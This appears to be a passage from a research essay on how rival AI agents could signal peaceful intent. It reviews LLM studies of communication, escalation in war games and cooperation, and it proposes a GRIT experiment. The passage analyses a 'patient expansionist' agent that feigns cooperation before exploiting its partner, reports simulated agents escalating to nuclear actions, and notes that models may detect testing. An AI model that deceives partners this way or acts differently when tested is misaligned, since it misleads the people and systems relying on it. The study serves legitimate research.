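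Agents switched between their two actions in 63.8 per cent of rounds without messages and in 18.9 per cent with them. The change was statistically significant in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and messages made play less steady in five. Mutual cooperation also rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers that covered only the prisoner's dilemma, also found smoother average cooperation with messages for most combinations of model and setting.

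Steadier play by a rival would help A, because A cannot recognize a deliberate change in conduct as a signal if the rival also changes at random. But much of the improvement came from Qwen and Granite, which without messages switched actions in over 90 per cent of rounds, even in games where one action was always better. Messages mostly removed that alternation. In the stag hunt, the game most like a meeting of two security-seeking agents, messages made no measurable difference to Falcon and cut Gemma's switching by only about 5 points.

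In a test that replaced the messages but kept the history of play fixed, meaningless text steadied Falcon's next move about as much as the partner's real message did. For Qwen, the real message had nearly twice the effect of meaningless text. So a message may change some models' behaviour merely by being there. In that case, A could not infer from a change in B's behaviour that B had understood a reassurance.

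Past conduct also changed a message's effect. The researchers compared a standard message about mutual benefit with one that put the sender first, after the partner had cooperated and after it had defected. In Gemma and Granite, which message produced more switching depended on the partner's last move. This is encouraging for a sender that keeps its promises. However, the study measured how steadily the receiver played, not whether it trusted its partner, and no partner was trying to deceive it.

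Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, came closer to a test with hidden types by giving each agent a cooperative or selfish personality that the other agent did not know. Four models (GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3) played four different games, either once or for ten rounds, for a total of 26,880 games. Before choosing, the agents exchanged ordinary sentences, lists of ten numbers, or nothing. In some games, a random number generator supplied the numbers instead.

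The researchers tested whether receivers used the numbers by checking whether an agent's choice depended on the number it had received most often. In one-round games, it did in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game and personalities when the sender was told to communicate, where about three would be expected by chance. When the numbers were truly random, the choice depended on them in none of 53 combinations. But when the sending model was asked only to produce random numbers, the choice still depended on them in 23 of 57. Receivers were responding to regularities in the other model's output that it had not been told to include.

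Ordinary language often reduced cooperation between a cooperative and a selfish agent in the one-round stag hunt. Without language, the cooperative agent nearly always cooperated and the selfish one nearly always defected, so the average cooperation rate was about 50 per cent. With language, Mistral Large's average was 27 per cent, which means the cooperative agent cooperated at most 54 per cent of the time. It may have learned from the conversation that its partner was selfish and protected itself, in which case talking was useful. It may also have become confused. The averages combine the two agents, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

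The effect also changed with the model. Two selfish copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 2 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when they could talk, and 53 per cent when they exchanged decimal numbers. Talk increased cooperation between selfish GPT-4o agents in the same game. Anyone who designs A's announcements would have to test them on B's model, which B's firm may not disclose.

### Making an agent less likely to escalate

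A firm might prefer to make its agent less prone to escalate before trying to signal anything. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested two simple ways to do this in a war game. They were responding to a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models escalated while running simulated nations. Elbaum and Panter kept that study's eight nations, 14 days and 27 possible actions, but used one small model, Mistral-7B, and only the neutral starting scenario. They ran each version ten times.

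The first method was to lower the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The second was to add a prompt that made the model write privately about de-escalation before acting.

| Version | Average escalation score per nation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original prompt | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Prompt with 50 words of advice about escalation | not given | −8% |
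| Prompt to reflect on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Prompt to reflect on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The lowest temperature and the de-escalation prompt each cut posturing by over 40 per cent and violent escalation by over 80 per cent. The baseline produced 0.08 nuclear actions per nation per game, or about six over ten games, and the de-escalation prompt produced none. Nuclear actions probably clustered within a few games, so the difference between six and none is weaker evidence than it seems. Even the calmer versions escalated somewhat as the game went on.

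The lowest temperature also narrowed the range of scores from roughly 1–12 to 1–5, which could make A's deliberate concessions easier to notice.

All eight nations received the same treatment, so the experiment does not show how a calm agent would fare among aggressive ones. GPT-5.2's open-ended games suggest that such an agent could do badly. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so an agent that never acted would score very well. The equivalent for A would be a defender that keeps the peace with B by failing to catch intruders.

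A calming prompt is also poor reassurance for B, because A's firm can delete it at any time.

### From war games to network defence

Some of a model's tendencies seem to persist across settings. Payne saw strong parallels with an earlier tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents there too, and OpenAI's cooperated even when this put them at a disadvantage. If such habits also appear in commerce or network defence, a firm could learn something about a rival's agent from published games.

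But small changes in how a game is framed can have large effects. Lorè and colleagues kept the payoffs fixed and changed only the setting, and all five cases in which messages made play less steady had a social or team setting. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game but won most of those with deadlines. A model's behavior in a simulated nuclear crisis may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave when a firm tells it to protect servers.

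War games also leave out most of what restrains a company's agent. A simulated leader doesn't answer to customers, courts or engineers, and its prompt may contain an aggressive biography. But an agent that defends a network has real tools and can do harm without choosing an option labelled as an attack.

So war games are more useful for finding ways reassurance can fail than for estimating how often it will. Payne's games give A's firm a reason to test whether its agent stays honest as the stakes rise and whether a deadline changes its behaviour. The firm would need to run those tests with its own prompts and tools.

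### An experiment on GRIT between agents

None of these studies let an agent give up some of its payoff to make a message more credible, and none used announced steps that grow when the other side reciprocates. Nobody appears to have published a test of GRIT between language-model agents, or between agents that learn by trial and error, though such a test would be cheap to run and a small study could easily have escaped notice.

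A scripted agent A would take four announced steps of sizes α/8, α/4, α/2 and α, then enter a main round of size 1. At α = 0.8, the steps would be the 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 used earlier. B, a language model, would see each step and then reciprocate or exploit it. If B exploited a step, the series would end.

The experimenter would set B's type through its scoring rules and avoid words such as "selfish". Using the first section's payoffs, a security-seeking B would score 2 for reciprocating and 1 for exploiting, and an expansionist B would score the reverse. Each score would be multiplied by the size of the step. One expansionist version would count only the current step, as if its firm were about to replace it, while a patient version would count the whole series.

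If the patient version reciprocates all four steps and then exploits the main round, it scores 1.875α + 2. If it exploits the fourth step instead, it scores 2.875α. It should therefore wait for the main round unless α is above 2.

| Type of B | Prediction at α = 0.2 or 0.8 | Prediction at α = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | Reciprocates throughout | Reciprocates throughout |
| Expansionist, counts only the current step | Exploits the first step | Exploits the first step |
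| Patient expansionist | Reciprocates four steps, then exploits the main round | Exploits the fourth step |

The threshold of 2 is the earlier bound for deterring mimicry, 2t, when trust t is at its maximum of 1. Because A's policy of conciliation is public, B is certain that A will cooperate in the main round, which makes deception as profitable as it can be.

The stopping rule would have A stop after one, three or twenty unanswered steps, depending on the game. In some games, the experimenter would hold back B's first two friendly answers, as if B's engineers had been slow to approve them, and A would repeat its opening step until it got an answer or reached its limit. In others, B would be a script that never answers. Comparing the limits would test the earlier trade-off between losses to a silent partner and the chance of winning over a slow one.

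Two comparison versions would help explain any success. One would take the same steps without announcing them, and the other would announce peaceful intentions but concede nothing. Lindskold's laboratory comparison of GRIT with tit-for-tat could not separate the effects of announcements from those of strategy in this way.

The same games could test how well models interpret signals. A second model would be given B's answers and estimate the probability that B is security-seeking. The experimenter could calculate the correct probability from how often each type gave those answers. If the three types are equally common and play as predicted, the correct probability after four friendly answers is 0.5 at α = 0.8, because the patient expansionist gives the same answers, and 1 at α = 2.5. A model that reports 0.9 in both cases is not accounting for the cost of the signal.

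Three types, three values of α and three stopping rules make 27 combinations. Playing 100 games of each, enough to distinguish a cooperation rate of 60 per cent from one of 80 per cent, would take 2,700 games per model. Presenting the same payoffs in four ways, as a nuclear crisis, a price negotiation, a dispute over scanning and a bare table of numbers, would take 10,800 games, fewer than Lorè and colleagues ran. Comparing the four versions would test directly whether a model's conduct in a war game predicts its conduct elsewhere.

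The experiment would have limits. A model that follows an expansionist scoring rule may behave differently from one whose firm wants a rival's data, and a model may detect that it is being tested. The patient type would also need to plan over only five moves, whereas a real intruder may wait for months.
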